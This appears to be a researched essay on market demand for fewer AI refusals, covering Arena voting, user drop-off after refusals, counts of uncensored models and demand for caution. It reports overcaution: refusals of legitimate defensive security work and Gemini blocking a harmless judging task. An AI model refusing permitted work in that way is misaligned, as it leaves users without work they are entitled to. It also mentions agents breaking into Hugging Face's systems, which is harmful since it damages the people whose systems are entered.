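Developers have good reason to care about this ranking. *Chatbot Arena*, a paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues on the site's team, lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that use the site, and describes human satisfaction as "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The site has also offered vote data to developers who want to improve their models, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns that developers may overfit to the ranking, learning to win votes without improving in general. LMArena disputed parts of that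 criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed.

Training on such votes should make an assistant more helpful and more agreeable in tone, and lead it to refuse less often and more gracefully. Pasch found that refusals did better when they were longer and closer to the subject of the prompt. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted worst to direct refusals and most mildly to partial compliance, and the style of the response affected their reactions far more than their intent did. An assistant that explains the problem and offers a harmless alternative can be both pleasant and safe. But it can't learn from votes which requests are dangerous, because voters penalize nearly all refusals.

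Some developers replace human votes with AI judges, which rate ethical refusals considerably higher than people do. A model trained on GPT-4's grades, as Zephyr was, may therefore keep more of its caution than one trained on the public's votes.

### Do people leave after a refusal?

Voting against a refusal costs nothing, so it doesn't show that the voter would stop using the product. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked at what people did next in public logs of conversations with 15 models. The method relies on the element of chance in how models write, which leads the same model to refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Two people, for example, gave Vicuna an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. The one it refused left, and the one it answered carried on. The quantity to estimate is:

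$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,]$$

*T* is 1 if the model's first response was a refusal. *Y*(1) is whether the user would send another message after a refusal, and *Y*(0) is whether the same user would send one after an answer. Nobody can observe both, so Kireyev estimates the missing one from conversations that began with very similar prompts. This assumes that nothing besides the opening prompt affects both whether the model refuses and how the user reacts.

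In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. For some models, a comparison that ignored the kind of prompt would have been badly misleading. Users of Koala, another early open chatbot, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but almost all of that difference came from the kind of prompt. The estimated effect of the refusal itself was about 3 points and not clearly different from zero.

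Users who keep writing after a refusal aren't always satisfied. Among GPT-3.5 users who did so, 78% of the messages repeated or escalated the request. Many people in these logs were enthusiasts and testers, so ordinary customers may react differently. The study also measured whether users sent another message, not whether they cancelled a subscription.

People also seem to prefer a wrong answer to none. In the experiment *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. When refusals were rare, explaining a refusal raised its average rating from 1.23 to 1.91. Refusals did not significantly lower satisfaction with the assistant's other answers, which suggests that an occasional refusal does limited damage.

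Developers outside the frontier may be able to gain business from the leading labs' caution. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate how moderation affects market shares. Proprietary models refused more but still held larger shares because their answers were better. Their strictness let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same policy, the proprietary models could gain share. These estimates come from a model of voting, so they are only a rough guide to what customers buy, but they give smaller developers a reason to copy ChatGPT's helpfulness and leave out some of its refusals.

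### Counting uncensored models

Some people go further and look for a model that never refuses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 such models on Hugging Face. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 12,360 repositories there tied to the removal of safeguards: 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

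It would be easy to read these as a rise of about 7% in a year, but the studies counted different things:

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any | Repositories tied to deliberate removal of safeguards |
| How they searched | Links between models and their training data | Keywords and the pages of known producers |
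| Check on accuracy | 84 sampled models, all uncensored | None by people |

The most downloaded entry in the earlier study is the base model Mistral 7B, with over 19 million downloads. Most people who downloaded it probably wanted a model to build on. The later study would not count it because it had no safeguards to remove.

The later study found that producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. But the jump followed the release of a tool that made them much easier to produce, so it is better evidence of supply than of demand. Software projects that use, recommend or default to uncensored models are a slightly better sign of interest. 10a Labs found 1,643 of these projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. That growth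 began to accelerate before the tool appeared.

None of these numbers measures how many people use the models. People repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Downloads are a poor measure of use because someone can download twenty models and use none of them, and a website can serve thousands of visitors from a single download. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each, which suggests that most have a small following. Figures for actual users are rare, but Lin and colleagues cite one for Muah.AI, a web service that runs on such models. It reportedly had more than 14,000 users, many of them paying $19.99 a month, which is far fewer than ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

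### Why people want fewer refusals

The GitHub projects give some idea of what people do with uncensored models. General chatbots make up 37%, and security tools and document processing 16% each. Erotic role-play and storytelling account for 92 projects. 10a Labs classified 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous. An AI model sorted the projects, and nobody measured its error rate. Still, a good deal of this demand is for uses that safety training is meant to prevent.

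Other people have ordinary reasons for wanting a model that refuses less. Writers want convincing villains, and researchers sometimes have to show a model unpleasant material to study it. When Lipphardt et al. (2026) compared how strictly commercial chatbots moderate their answers, they tried to use Google's Gemini as one of the judges. According to Lantern, Gemini blocked every attempt on safety grounds, although the task was only to decide which of two answers was more heavily moderated.

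The best documented case comes from security work. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had to work out what they had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading models through their commercial services, but the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this happened because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models it tried first as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

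Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, but the problem isn't limited to Hugging Face. Scale Labs tested requests for legitimate defensive work and found that 12.2% were refused outright, including 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when the request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the user had explained that the work was defensive.

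The case is weaker evidence for removing safeguards. GLM-5.2 was Zhipu's standard release, and the loose restrictions that helped Hugging Face would also help an attacker. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). The programme meets defenders' demand for access without lifting the restrictions for everyone, but this approach can't work for open weights.

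The same report describes fears that American guardrails will drive customers to Chinese models. GLM-5.2 climbed the usage charts, but it also cost less than the American models and was nearly as good at programming, so it is hard to tell how many customers chose it because it answers requests that those models refuse. The question matters to Chinese developers because, as Graylin and colleagues report, they earn little from general assistants at home and get a growing share of their revenue from abroad.

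### Businesses and parents

Many customers want cautious models. A bank doesn't want its chatbot to insult people or give illegal advice, and a parent doesn't want a child's homework helper to write erotica. Neither preference appears in the Arena's data, because banks and parents are choosing a model for somebody else to use. These preferences are also unlikely to be visible on Hugging Face, where download counts don't show whether people chose a model for its caution.

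There seems to be no good estimate of the size of this demand. The proprietary models' larger shares could reflect customers who value caution, but Kireyev and Vitorino also found that those models gave better answers, which may be the whole explanation. Mistral built Shieldstral, which suggests that it expects businesses to want moderation, but it released the tool for free download, so there are no sales to count. Business customers seem to encourage fuller documentation, but that doesn't show that they want models to refuse requests.

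Some indirect evidence comes from how companies treat different customers. Lipphardt et al. found that companies moderated the answers of major commercial models more strictly on their public websites than through their interfaces for software developers. Companies apparently expect the general public, including children, to need more protection and business customers to set more of their own rules. A business that wants a very cautious chatbot for its customers may therefore still prefer to buy a permissive model, as long as it can add restrictions itself.

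Demand for caution may be stronger than sales figures show, because it often appears only after something has gone wrong. A jury's $375 million verdict against Meta over children's safety was large even for Meta, but one verdict is weak evidence of how many parents would choose a stricter assistant. By contrast, a company can use Kireyev's method to estimate what it loses through refusals from its own logs, for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. A product manager who has only that estimate will see a reason to refuse less, with no estimate of the harm that refusals prevent.
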